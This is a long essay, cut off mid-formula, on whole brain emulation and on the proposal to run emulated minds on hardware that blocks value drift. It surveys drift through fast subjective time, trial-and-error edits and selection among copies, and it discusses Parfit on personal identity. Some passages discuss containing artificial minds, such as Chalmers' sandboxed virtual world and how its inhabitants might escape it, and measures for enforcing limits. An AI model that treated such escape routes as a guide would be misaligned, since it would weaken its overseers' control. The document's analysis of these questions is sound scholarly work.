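# Hardware limits that keep emulated human minds from drifting away from human values

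## The proposal and the minds it concerns

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a human mind as software, and nobody is close to achieving it. Scientists would scan one person's brain in very fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it thinks, remembers and decides as that person would. The resulting mind is an emulated person, also called an "upload" or an "em".

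An emulated person's whole mind would be stored as data in a computer's memory, where someone could easily edit it, copy it, or replace the program that runs it. After enough of these changes, an emulated person might no longer care about the things humans care about. Value drift is change over time in what a mind ultimately cares about, whether or not anyone intended it. One proposed remedy is to prevent large changes by running emulated people only on hardware with a built-in limit, called a hardware block, that makes certain changes to a mind impossible or stops the mind from running once they are made. The simplest example of such a limit is a memory chip that nobody can rewrite because the maker has blown a fuse inside it.

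### From a brain to a running program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons with electrodes or fluorescent markers, and they switch selected neurons on and off to see how the others respond. After the animal dies, they fix its brain chemically and cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, which destroys the brain. They image every slice under an electron microscope and trace each neuron through the stack to produce a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which. Finally, they build a model with that wiring and tune it until its activity matches the recordings.

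The finished product has two parts. The brain state is the stored data describing the emulated brain at one moment, including its connections and memories. The emulator is the program that computes how the brain changes from one moment to the next. If *s*(*t*) is the brain state at time *t* and *x*(*t*) is whatever comes in through the senses, the emulator is a function *F* such that

*s*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*s*(*t*), *x*(*t*)).

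Running the person means applying *F* repeatedly. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (Carboncopies Foundation, 2026) gives the more familiar example of a program that reproduces the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, faithfully enough to run its old software unmodified. The program corresponds to *F*, and the contents of the old machine's memory to *s*.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that copies only a person's outward behaviour. They reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs by reproducing the brain's own internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none.

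By the autumn of 2026, researchers had complete wiring diagrams for a few small animals but no validated emulation of any of them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about ten complete connectomes. Yet scientists have still failed to emulate its brain activity, according to Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed for the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* He concludes that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. For the mouse, the largest densely mapped piece that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping the whole mouse brain will take another 10 to 15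 years. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, with roughly 16,000 identified cells, of which proofreaders had fully checked 104. Computing power is the lesser obstacle. Large clusters of graphics chips have already run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, but nobody has the measurements needed to make such a network emulate a particular person.

Andregg (2026) made a larger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announcing in March that Eon Systems, the company he heads, had used a model of the fly connectome to drive a virtual fly's body with "91% behavior accuracy". The model used one of the simplest kinds of neuron, in which charge builds up, leaks away, and triggers a spike if it crosses a threshold. The Carboncopies Foundation replied that the walking and grooming in the company's video came from routines already programmed into the virtual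 body, and that the brain model merely triggered them. Two weeks after the announcement, a preprint showed a network based on a worm's connectome controlling a digital fly's body, as The Transmitter recounts in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can do this, then realistic behaviour is poor evidence that a model's internal workings match the animal's.

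### Four ways an emulated person can change

**Ordinary learning.** Here *F* stays the same and *s* changes because *F* is working normally. Connections strengthen, weaken, sprout and die off as they would in a biological brain. Zanichelli and colleagues require this of even a minimal brain emulation, and the top level of their behaviour scale is a model that keeps learning for years. The hardware therefore has to allow learning, whatever else it blocks, because freezing the brain state entirely would leave a person who could not form new memories and would not meet their definition of an emulation.

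In an **edit to the brain state**, someone overwrites part of *s* from outside the loop, for example to delete a memory or strengthen the connections behind a motive. Self-modification is when an emulated person deliberately edits her own brain state or changes her own emulator. *3. Uploading* (Dearnaley, 2023), a forum essay on ethics and digital minds, lists ease of modification among the standard advantages that such minds have over biological ones. *Whole brain emulation*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, says that an emulation could keep backups while it experimented on itself. A bad experiment would then be easy to undo, provided someone recognised that it was bad.

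**Changes to the emulator.** A programmer can change the function *F* without changing the stored brain data, for example by altering the rule by which connections strengthen or by increasing the effect of dopamine across the whole brain. A comparison of brain states saved just before and just after the change would at first show no difference, though the person would start to feel and choose differently from the next moment on. *Feasible Mind Uploading* (2014) treats easily modified functions as a convenience of emulation on general-purpose computers, but they also leave a way for a mind's values to drift. The paper holds that a mature emulation will eventually need a suitable computing substrate.

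**Replacement by an altered copy.** Someone copies *s*, edits the copy, starts it running and shuts down the original. No running mind has changed, but a near-twin with different values has replaced the first person. Copying can also shift the values of a whole society without any edits, even if every individual stays the same. According to the LessWrong page, the values of the most-copied uploads could come to dominate.

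These kinds of change overlap somewhat. Anyone who controls *x*(*t*), everything an emulated person sees and hears, could change her values a great deal through ordinary learning alone. The distinction still matters because a mechanism that catches one kind of change may miss another, and the claim that "the hardware prevents modification" is vague unless it specifies which kind.

### The argument in six premises

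The hardware proposal seems to have no founding paper. It exists only in scattered remarks, mostly in forum posts and comments, and these leave many of the steps unsaid. What follows is a reconstruction of the argument that a defender would need:

1. Early emulated people share human values.
2. They can change far more than biological people can.
3. Enough change would end their tie to humanity.
4. Losing that tie would be bad.
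5. Hardware can bound how far they change.
6. The bound will hold, for as long as it has to and against people who want it gone.

Conclusion: emulated people should run only on hardware of this kind.

The first four premises give a reason to want a block, and the last two give a reason to think one is possible. The conclusion that the block should be used also assumes that someone may rightly impose such a limit on a person, which is a separate moral question.

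Two published remarks come closest to the proposal, but neither is very close. Dearnaley argues that society must either forbid most of the special powers of uploads, such as duplication and easy self-improvement, or attach costs and controls to them. This would limit self-modification, but he does not place the limit in hardware, and his purpose is to keep uploads from outcompeting biological people. One control he suggests would even require uploads to be modified, to make them better disposed towards others than before. A block that kept people close to their scanned selves would interfere with that requirement.

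In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) describes an engineering approach in which artificial minds live in a virtual world, with one set of processes computing the world's physics and a separate set computing the minds. However closely the inhabitants examined their virtual bodies, they would presumably never find their brains, which would make it harder for them to access and enhance their own workings. This design builds in a barrier to self-modification, but Chalmers offers it mainly for testing non-human AI in its early stages. The separation is also part of the software architecture, so whoever runs the computer could undo it. Chalmers adds that the inhabitants might get around the barrier by building computers within their world and designing new minds on them.

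Neither author combines the three elements that define the proposal: it limits change, it does so in the physical machine, and its purpose is to preserve human values. Later sections test premises 2 to 6. Premise 1 has to come first, because the value of holding a mind near its starting point depends on how good that starting point is.

### Whether emulated people start with human values

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a two-day meeting of about thirty researchers, states the premise very confidently. It describes emulation as a potential route to software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". In this literature, "aligned" means roughly that a mind's goals fit the interests of the people it affects.

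Chalmers makes a more careful case. He expects an emulation to have "the same basic values" as its human source, because it reproduces a system that already has values. Designers of a machine built from scratch would have to give it values, by programming them or by rewarding the right behaviour during training, and either method can go wrong. Chalmers allows that an emulation's less basic values may differ from ours. For example, an emulated person who values self-preservation, as most of us do, may for that reason care more about the fate of emulated people than the rest of us would. The differences would grow if designers made many emulations of one person, or adjusted an emulation's values after setting it up. Human values are also imperfect, though Chalmers takes some comfort in thinking that we understand their imperfections well. The first of his maxims for handling machine intelligence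 is to pursue human-based AI, if possible.

Dearnaley thinks the version of this argument he has seen on LessWrong is dangerously wrong. He grants that a high-fidelity upload would have all the desires and drives of a human being, but objects that having human desires is different from caring about other people's. Stalin had human desires, as does everyone whom locks and police exist to restrain. Most people have a working conscience, which makes them much better aligned than a machine with an arbitrary goal. But Dearnaley says a properly aligned agent would have no self-interested desires at all, and he doubts that even very good parents meet that standard. Ordinary people can live alongside each other because their powers are roughly equal and the law can reach them. He argues that a person given a much faster or much improved mind would usually become a tyrant. He considers uploading people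 without first succeeding at aligning AI more dangerous than developing AI without uploading.

A more recent forum essay, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, supports the optimists with an argument from introspection. Scanning a person and running the copy faster would produce a more capable mind that may be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one, the original. The essay's author would not exploit such a copy and does not expect that he or she, as the copy, would scheme against the original, but concedes that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might well rebel. This is a fair existence proof, but it concerns a person's loyalty to herself and does not address Dearnaley's worry, which is about loyalty to everybody else.

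The objection weakens premise 1 less than it first appears to. Chalmers and Dearnaley both accept the premise if it means that early emulated people have the range of values that humans have. They disagree about how reassuring that is. Dearnaley's standard for alignment is also extremely high. For most purposes it would be enough if a person with great power left others alive and free, and plenty of people might pass that test. His evidence that they would not comes largely from the record of autocrats, which he admits may be a biased sample, since people who end up with absolute power have often sought it. A project that chose carefully whom to scan might find people who would use power better than those autocrats did.

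The objection matters more later in the argument, at premise 4. A hardware block would preserve the values of whoever was scanned, even someone like Stalin, and would not by itself make anyone safe with superhuman abilities. The defender therefore cannot say in premise 4 that drift is bad because it would spoil *good* values. Premise 1 supports at most the claim that drift would replace familiar, mixed human values with values that could be anything. That is still a serious reason to fear drift, but a weaker one than the Foresight Institute's phrase suggests.

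A second doubt about premise 1 concerns accuracy, and I suspect it is the more serious one for the first emulations.

 

Dearnaley says the technical details of uploading hardly matter, and would count even a statistical model trained on data about a person as an upload if it were accurate enough. The diary example of Zanichelli and colleagues is a reason to doubt this. They expect a model that has learned someone's outward patterns to do well in familiar situations and fail in new ones, and life as fast, copyable software would be new in almost every respect. A true emulation should do better, but nobody yet knows which biological details it needs. Current models mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling by which dopamine and similar substances adjust whole circuits at once. These chemicals play a large part in mood and reward, so an emulation that handled them crudely could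 have a person's memories without having the same motives.

The first emulated people would probably be the least accurate copies. A block installed at the start would preserve the scan's errors along with the person, because correcting an error means editing the brain state or the emulator, which the block exists to prevent. The builders would have to leave time for repairs before installing the block, and decide when the emulation was faithful enough. The dispute over the virtual fly suggests they could learn little about that from behaviour alone. Whoever made the repairs could also choose the values that the hardware then preserved.

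## Why emulated people might drift from human values

Even if the first emulated person starts out with the same values as the person who was scanned, her values could drift later. A very long life might change them, and so might edits to her brain state or emulator. Competition among copies could also shift the values of the whole emulated population.

### A thousand years of experience in one year

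A faster computer can apply the emulator's update rule more often per second, which makes the emulated person live faster. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects the typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, she would live 1,000 subjective years, meaning years as she experiences them, in one calendar year. An 80-year lifetime would take 29 days. She would pass 122, the greatest human age on record, in the seventh week, and nobody has observed what people care about at the ages she would reach after that.

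In a simple model, each subjective year moves a person's values by a small distance *d*. If the yearly moves are in random directions, they partly cancel, and after *n* years her values have typically moved about *d*√*n*. If steady pressure pushes them all the same way, they have moved *dn*. A thousand years would then produce about 3.5 times as much change as an 80-year life in the random case, and 12.5 times as much under steady pressure. Drift would be milder if a settled character kept pulling her back, because the distance would level off. Human lives are too short to establish which of these three patterns is right.

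Hanson gives some reason to expect drift to level off. He thinks that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt to one environment. Within a few subjective centuries, an emulated worker could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire, and employers would go back to copies saved at a younger age. This would limit how far any working individual drifted, but his argument concerns skills, and a mind too rigid to learn a new job could still grow strange in other ways. In an earlier paper, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson allowed that after a few hundred or thousand subjective years emulations might "go crazy in some now unknown way".

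Retiring old emulated people would not stop the culture around them from changing. In the Jim Rutt Show podcast interview *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson argues that biological people's values about work, family and death already change greatly, and faster than they used to. An emulated society running at 1,000 times human speed could go through a thousand years of such change every calendar year, and biological people would have little chance to take part. A remark that took them ten seconds to make would last almost three hours for an emulated listener.

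Copies of one person would also drift apart from each other. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects this and proposes deleting each copy after a limited time as a remedy. Hanson adds that copies might diverge on purpose. He reports that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, and infers that someone with a million copies would try even harder to be different from them, including in her values.

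### Edits chosen by trial and error

Editing can change an emulated mind faster than experience can. Shulman describes how someone could find profitable edits without understanding the brain. An experimenter makes thousands or millions of copies of one saved emulation and gives each a different treatment, such as a teaching method or a software change that mimics a drug, brain surgery or a genetic change. The experimenter then tests how well each copy works, deletes all but the best performers to free up computers, and repeats the process with copies of those.

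Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, but the method can work even if very few changes help. If one alteration in 100,000 helped, a million trials would find about ten. The computing required might not be prohibitive either. Testing a million copies for a subjective year uses a million worker-years of computing. An alteration that raised output by 1% across a workforce of a billion emulations would add ten million worker-years every year, enough to recover the computing used in about five weeks. This assumes the alteration works in every emulation, but Shulman expects some to work only in copies of the original subject.

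An experimenter who measures only output will keep an alteration that raises output even if it also dulls the worker's affection for her friends. Shulman argues that, even if nobody wanted this result, intense competition might force firms to adopt changes that raise productivity but increase the risk of insanity or altered values, because rivals that adopted such changes would otherwise drive them out of business. He warns that after enough rounds, the population might be one that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

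Some evidence from biological people suggests that an edit made for one purpose could disturb values. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, argues that moral dispositions are complex and fragile when people intervene in them with technology. For example, a drug that makes individuals more cooperative can also make them more parochial, and so lead to conflict between groups. An emulation's editors could be far more precise than a drug, but they would need to know what to avoid, and trial and error appeals to them because they lack that knowledge.

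People might also edit themselves into different values even without competition. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, imagines someone who finds the idea of permanent bliss unappealing. After a bad day, she adjusts her brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss now seems less unappealing, so she adjusts it a little more. Because each edit changes how she judges the next one, she could approve every step toward a condition she would have refused at the start.

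Some edits would deliberately target values. Shulman describes a person, A, who makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. B may care mainly about B, and C mainly about C, so A has a reason to alter them until they care equally about each other. An employer could use the same experimental methods to keep values steady, by putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations and keeping only those whose motives it trusts. Experimental alteration therefore moves minds towards whatever the experimenter tests for and leaves untested traits free to drift. A firm would probably test for loyalty to the firm before it tested for attachment to humanity.

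### Selection among copies

Hanson explained in 1994 how competition could shift values even if nobody edited the emulated minds. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. As copies multiply, wages fall, and lawyers with high standards stop copying themselves. Those who would accept a harder life continue until the wage approaches the lowest that any of them will take. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. Across the economy, the dominant values would soon be those of the few initial emulations most willing to work hard for very little. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with "extreme and pliable values", because those people would be the most likely to repay.

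The same pressure would act on attitudes to death. Hanson expects selection to favour people who regard the loss of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. Shulman explains how a firm could benefit from this attitude by saving a worker at her moment of peak concentration, running a fresh copy for each short task, and deleting the copy when the task was done. This might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but most people would try to escape. Groups of copies that accepted deletion for the sake of shared aims, which Shulman calls superorganisms, would outcompete people who resisted it.

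At first, this selection would make the emulated population a very lopsided sample of humanity, but its values would stay within the range that humans already have. Shulman points, for example, to a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere.

Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), on which both Shulman and Sotala draw, gives a reason to think that selection might go further. People enjoy humour, love, art, play, friendship and parenting for their own sake, but they have these preferences because such preferences helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In an economy of copyable minds, reproductive success would depend on acquiring hardware to run more copies, and a love of dancing might not help with that. In one passage that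 Sotala quotes, Bostrom suggests that the fittest minds might do nothing but repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". In another, people hand over their arithmetic, then their language, and finally their personal decisions to specialised programs, until no conscious experience remains. Both scenarios depend on engineers being able to produce job skills separately from the traits that normally accompany them, a condition Anna Salamon describes in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*.

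Sotala illustrates the argument with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The virus no longer had to make a protein coat, as it did in nature, so shorter strands that copied faster took over. By Sotala's figures, the RNA shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. He thinks human nature could change in a similar way, because it too depends on constraints: people have separate minds, cannot rewrite their desires, and cannot copy their best workers. Emulation would loosen all of these. In his terms, a hardware block is an attempt to restore one of them.

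The comparison is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, Spiegelman's RNA only had to replicate, whereas an emulated worker would also have to pay for her computer, so selection would preserve the abilities her work required. For many jobs, these might include much ordinary human sociability. Second, RNA mutates as it replicates, while emulations are copied exactly, so new kinds of mind could appear only through experience or editing. Without those, selection could only change what share of the population each scanned person's copies made up.

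Where there is some variation to work on, a tiny advantage is enough. Suppose one emulation in a million belongs to a lineage that grows 1% faster per generation than everyone else. Each generation multiplies the ratio of that lineage to the rest by 1.01, whether the total population is growing, shrinking or standing still. The lineage reaches parity, or half the population, after *t* generations, where

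10⁻⁶ × 1.01^*t* = 1, so *t* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,390.

It would reach 99% of the population after about 460 more generations. The number of years this would take depends almost entirely on how long a generation lasts.

| Growth advantage per generation | Generations to parity | At 25 years per generation | At one day per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,390 | about 35,000 years | under 4 years |
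| 10% | 145 | about 3,600 years | about 5 months |
| 50% | 34 | about 850 years | about 5 weeks |

In the model, every descendant inherits the full advantage, which is more plausible for emulations than for children, since a copy inherits everything. The advantage also lasts, although in practice rivals might imitate it. One generation a day is probably too fast for most of the population. A worker copied in the morning and deleted at night leaves no descendants, so the relevant generation length is the time between replacements of the saved template that firms copy. On the other hand, a growth advantage of 1% may be far too small. Shulman argues that if wages barely covered the rent on hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let one lineage outbid the others for computers, and the others could not afford hardware to run on.

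Shulman and Sotala both mention Bostrom's own answer, a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the top of the world order that could control evolution. Shulman thinks superorganisms might make a singleton easier to form, but Sotala expects all such efforts to fail.

### The case that emulations would stay human

Hanson accepts most of this account of selection but still expects the emulations it produces to be recognisably human. His main reason is that people could build emulations while knowing very little about how brains work. Programmers can move a program to a new kind of machine without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, the builders of an emulation would need good models of cells and synapses, but not a theory of how the whole brain produces thoughts or motives. Because they would not understand what they had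 copied, they would be unable to redesign it, so Hanson expects them to manage only a "limited set of tweaks".

The brain's evolutionary history supports the same conclusion. Hanson notes that evolution mostly left old, complex systems in the brain alone and added new abilities by wrapping new parts around them. In *The Age of Em* he predicts that the most entrenched features would last longest, such as those that support social life or are shared with most other mammals. Emulated people would still fall in love, tell stories about conflict, gossip about status and grow attached to their teams. Because they would be poor, they would lean towards the values of farming societies, with more respect for honour, religion, hierarchy and hard work, and less for leisure and variety. A great many humans have lived by such values, though a reader in a rich country might dislike them.

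Hanson's opponents think brains would be easier to alter than he does. *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which he compares the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, the machine instructions that remain when the readable original is lost. He argues that an engineer given dozens of tangled examples of such code would find it very hard to extract a clean, general design. Rafal Smigrodzki replies that brains are modular and organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles, so an engineer might need to learn only those. He points out that a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software can already bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and move a limb. He thinks engineers with access to every cell could protect an emulated person's most important memories and attitudes while clearing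 out the rest.

Hanson answers that one example does not show that brains are more modular than ordinary software. He is right about the example, because bypassing the route from an intention to a limb shows little about how to change what someone intends. But his reply does not settle how modular the brain is, and the analogy between brains and software may fail in the way Smigrodzki suggests.

Even if Hanson is right, the brain's complexity protects emulations only against redesign. Salamon agrees that the brain resembles spaghetti code and was probably not built for modular self-improvement. But she argues that evolution improved it by trying variations, and that people could do the same, then immediately copy any success across all their hardware. The experiments in Shulman's paper work this way. Most changes to a tangled system break it, so these experiments would be wasteful but still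 possible. Hanson's own forecast of near-subsistence wages is for a time when about 1,000 useful tweaks are available.

Hanson thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any large human capacity, but that their inclinations, "such as for art, sex, or parenting", are more likely to weaken. Those inclinations are a large part of what people care about. A person might keep every capacity needed to love a child but have no wish to raise one. Even if Hanson is right that emulations would stay recognisably human, their values could still drift a long way.

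### How long ignorance would protect them

The protection Hanson describes is temporary by his own account. He wrote in 1994 that the era of emulations would end when cheap human-level AI arrived, or when people learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off partial minds. He found it particularly hard to see beyond that point. In *The Age of Em*, he extrapolates from the lengths of earlier economic eras and suggests that this one might last a year or two. That would be one or two thousand subjective years for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, but would give a legislature of biological humans very little time to react.

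Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman, argues more generally that a world of emulations "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, then emulated researchers can design it faster. Such a world therefore ends either in AGI or in some lasting halt to research. She illustrates the speed with the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. A four-year lead would give researchers running at 1,000 times human speed 4,000 years of work. Brain research would speed up in the same way. Emulated neuroscientists would also have better material than any biological laboratory, because they could pause a subject, read the state of every cell, and repeat an experiment from an identical starting point.

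Salamon concludes from this that emulation would probably improve humanity's prospects, because the leading project could spend its extra subjective time on safety. Her argument shows that the technical situation would change quickly, and values need not change with it. But it undermines any plan that relies on brains remaining too poorly understood to edit. She warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them.

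The period of ignorance may be even shorter than Hanson supposed. He assumed in 2016 that when emulations arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so capable AI systems may well already be doing neuroscience when the first people are emulated.

Users would lose little from a hardware block installed early, because they would know of few useful edits to give up. Each profitable edit discovered later would give somebody a reason to resist the block. But the builders need time to make repairs first, and for that they must learn how details of the brain produce moods and motives. An editor would need the same knowledge to change those motives, so the builders might finish their repairs at about the time that profitable edits became available.

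## What it would mean to stay tied to a human origin

The argument for a hardware block assumes that enough change would end an emulated person's tie to humanity. Before engineers could protect that tie, someone would have to say what it is. An emulated person who promised never to forget her roots could mean at least four things:

1. She will remember her life as a biological human.
2. She will stay psychologically connected to her earlier self, so that many of her beliefs, intentions, habits and traits come directly from the person she was.
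3. She will keep the same ultimate values, meaning the things she wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else.
4. She will go on caring about biological humans.

Some people would also require membership of the human species, which they think only flesh-and-blood people have. On that definition, the scan ends the emulation's tie to its human origin, so no later limit on how the emulation changes could preserve it.

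### How the four ties come apart

An emulated person could keep her memories and still lose most of her connection to the human she came from. Suppose edits give an emulated woman a new temperament, new ambitions and no interest in anyone biological, but leave her memories intact. She can describe her mother's kitchen down to the tiles, but it means no more to her than a royal court means to a historian who describes it. Her memories are one kind of psychological connection to the girl in the kitchen, but she has too few other kinds for the two to be closely connected.

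A different edit might erase all of a man's memories of past experiences and replace his deepest aims, including his concern for other people. He would keep the rest, such as his dry humour, vocabulary, taste in music, skill at chess and thousands of ordinary beliefs about how the world works. By number, most of the connections between him and his earlier self would remain.

A mathematician might have only one ultimate value, the advance of mathematics, which she wants for its own sake. She looks after biological humans because they are the only mathematicians. Centuries after her scan, she has lost her early memories and her old character, and emulated minds do all the mathematics. Her ultimate value hasn't changed, but she no longer cares what happens to biological people. Few real people are so single-minded, but much concern for others depends partly on needing them. This is a problem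 for the proposal, because a block that kept her ultimate values fixed would not prevent the change that biological people had most reason to fear.

An emulation can also care for biological humans after losing every other tie to its human origin. Editors could erase an emulated misanthrope's past and make him a devoted guardian of biological people. He would have lost his memories, character and old values, but the people he looked after would welcome the change.

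Different people therefore have reasons to protect different ties. Biological humans need emulated people to care about them, or at least to leave them in peace. An emulated person may care more about her memories and character. The fear behind the proposal is mainly about values, so a defender of the hardware block should want it to protect ultimate values and care for humans, and should treat memory and connectedness as useful mostly where they help do so.

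Families who have watched a relative's mind deteriorate seem to rank the ties in a similar order. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols recruited 248 people with a family member who had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. ALS mainly affects movement, so it served as a control. They measured how much the patients seemed to have become different people. Damage to the moral faculty played the primary role, according to their abstract in Neuroscience News' *Moral Traits, Not Memory, Considered Core Component of Our Identity*. Memory loss did not make someone seem like a different person, Strohminger says in Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass*. The study concerns how patients appear to others, and moral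 traits such as empathy and politeness are not quite the same as ultimate values, since someone can turn rude without giving up an ideal. But it suggests that a block designed to preserve memories would miss much of what people mean when they say that someone is still herself.

### Connectedness and continuity

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) distinguishes two ways a person now can be related to a person in the past, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct connections, such as remembering an experience the earlier person had, carrying out an intention she formed, or still having a belief or desire she had. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the number of direct connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity consists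 of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

A chain of strong connections preserves continuity between a person's earlier and later selves, even if those two selves are no longer strongly connected to each other. An adult is strongly connected to her self of yesterday, who was strongly connected to her self of the day before. This chain runs back twenty years without a break, yet she may remember almost nothing of any particular day at the far end. Suppose an emulated person loses 1% of her remaining original connections every month and forms new ones to replace them. Each month she is 99% connected to her self of the month before. After *n* months she keeps 0.99^*n* of the original connections, which is about 30% after ten years and less than one in 100,000 after a century.

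Two of Parfit's imaginary communities closely resemble emulated people. In one, people have everlasting bodies, but their direct psychological connections to their past selves reach back only about 500 years. When one of them says that he once explored the Himalayas, his listeners cannot assume that he remembers it or that his character then was anything like his present one. At the speed Hanson expects for a typical emulation, 500 subjective years would pass in six calendar months.

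In the other community, people reproduce by dividing in two, like amoebae, which is much like copying an emulation. The first person in the family tree is Eve, and the fiftieth is Quinquagesima. An unbroken chain of divisions joins them, but Quinquagesima may have nothing that distinguished Eve from her neighbours. She would still inherit what everyone in the community shares, such as knowing how to speak or swim. Similarly, an emulated person could lose every connection to the particular woman who was scanned and still have the fears, affections and sense of fairness that most humans have, which might be enough to keep her tied to humanity.

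Parfit argues that continuity cannot be all that matters. He asks the reader to imagine that, two days from now, she will remember only tomorrow's experiences. Her memory would be continuous, since each day would overlap with the next, but most people would deeply regret losing the rest of their past. Someone could also stop loving everyone she now loves without any break in continuity.

For Parfit, the value of surviving as some later person depends both on how connected the two are and on whether the later person's features are good. If hypnosis removed his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life, he would be much less connected to his earlier self but better off. But suppose that only two things give a man's life meaning, his struggle for socialism and his love of Wagner's music. If he merged with a conservative who hated Wagner,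 the opposed traits would cancel out and leave what Parfit calls a "tone-deaf floating voter". The man might think this nearly as bad as death. A device that only counted connections would not check whether the later person's features were good.

### How a chain of small changes can end anywhere

Parfit's case of the Nineteenth Century Russian shows how someone might try to stop his values from drifting. A young socialist will inherit vast estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as only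 "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe that she made the promise to someone else, so this man cannot release her from it.

The document works like a hardware block. The young man sets it up while he still has his ideals, so that his later self cannot undo it alone. He needs it because continuity would not protect him. He could change from a socialist into a contented landowner while remaining the same man from one day to the next.

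Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the husband has changed less than the story implies. He has lost his socialism, but he keeps memories, character traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". Beck is right, and this makes the example more useful here. The Russian has lost the tie he thought essential but kept much of his connectedness, so someone counting connections might judge him to be the same man.

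Beck also finds an inconsistency. Parfit's principles imply that one self cannot bind another by a promise, yet the young man signs away land that, if we treat the two as different selves, belongs to the later one. A legal document constrains the later man whether or not he is morally bound by it, and a hardware block would do the same. But anyone who justifies a block by saying that the drifted person would be somebody else has to explain why the original person had any right to constrain her.

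Parfit's Combined Spectrum, a range of possible operations on one man, sets no limit on where drift could lead. At the near end, surgeons do nothing. In the next case they replace a few of his cells with slightly different ones, so that he loses a few memories, gains a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life, and begins to enjoy acting. Further along they replace more cells, and at the far end they destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo as she was at thirty. The replica is plainly not the original man. Yet any two neighbouring cases differ by only a few cells and one small psychological change, and Parfit finds it very hard to believe that such a trivial difference could decide whether the man lives or dies. He concludes that in the middle of the range the question "Would that person be me?" has no answer, even for someone who knows everything the surgeons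 did.

Parfit presents these operations as alternatives, of which the man would undergo at most one. An editor working on an emulated person could perform them in sequence. If each step were small enough, each version would be strongly connected to the one before, and by Parfit's definition the final Garbo would be psychologically continuous with the original man. (On the strictest version of his view, tampering with a brain does not count as the right kind of cause. A wider version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause.) The same method could lead to Napoleon, whom Parfit uses in a similar case, or to a mind unlike any human who has ever lived.

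A defender could reply that people often draw arbitrary lines across smooth ranges, as engineers do and as speed limits do. Parfit accepts that people can stipulate a line in the Combined Spectrum, but he argues that because the choice is arbitrary, it would be irrational to regard the case just inside it as being as good as ordinary survival and the case just outside it as being as bad as death. This is a problem for a hardware block that stops a mind from running once it has changed too much, because it would treat two almost identical people in that way. A block that refused the last small change and let the person carry on as she was would be easier to defend.

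### What a machine could measure

To enforce a limit, a machine needs a number, or at least a yes or no. Three ways to get one seem possible: comparing stored brain states, testing behaviour, and asking a reference copy, which is a stored early version of the same mind.

The first is the easiest to compute. Let *r*ᵢ be the strength of connection *i* in the reference copy and *w*ᵢ its strength now. One simple measure of distance is

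*D* = Σ|*w*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ| / Σ|*r*ᵢ|,

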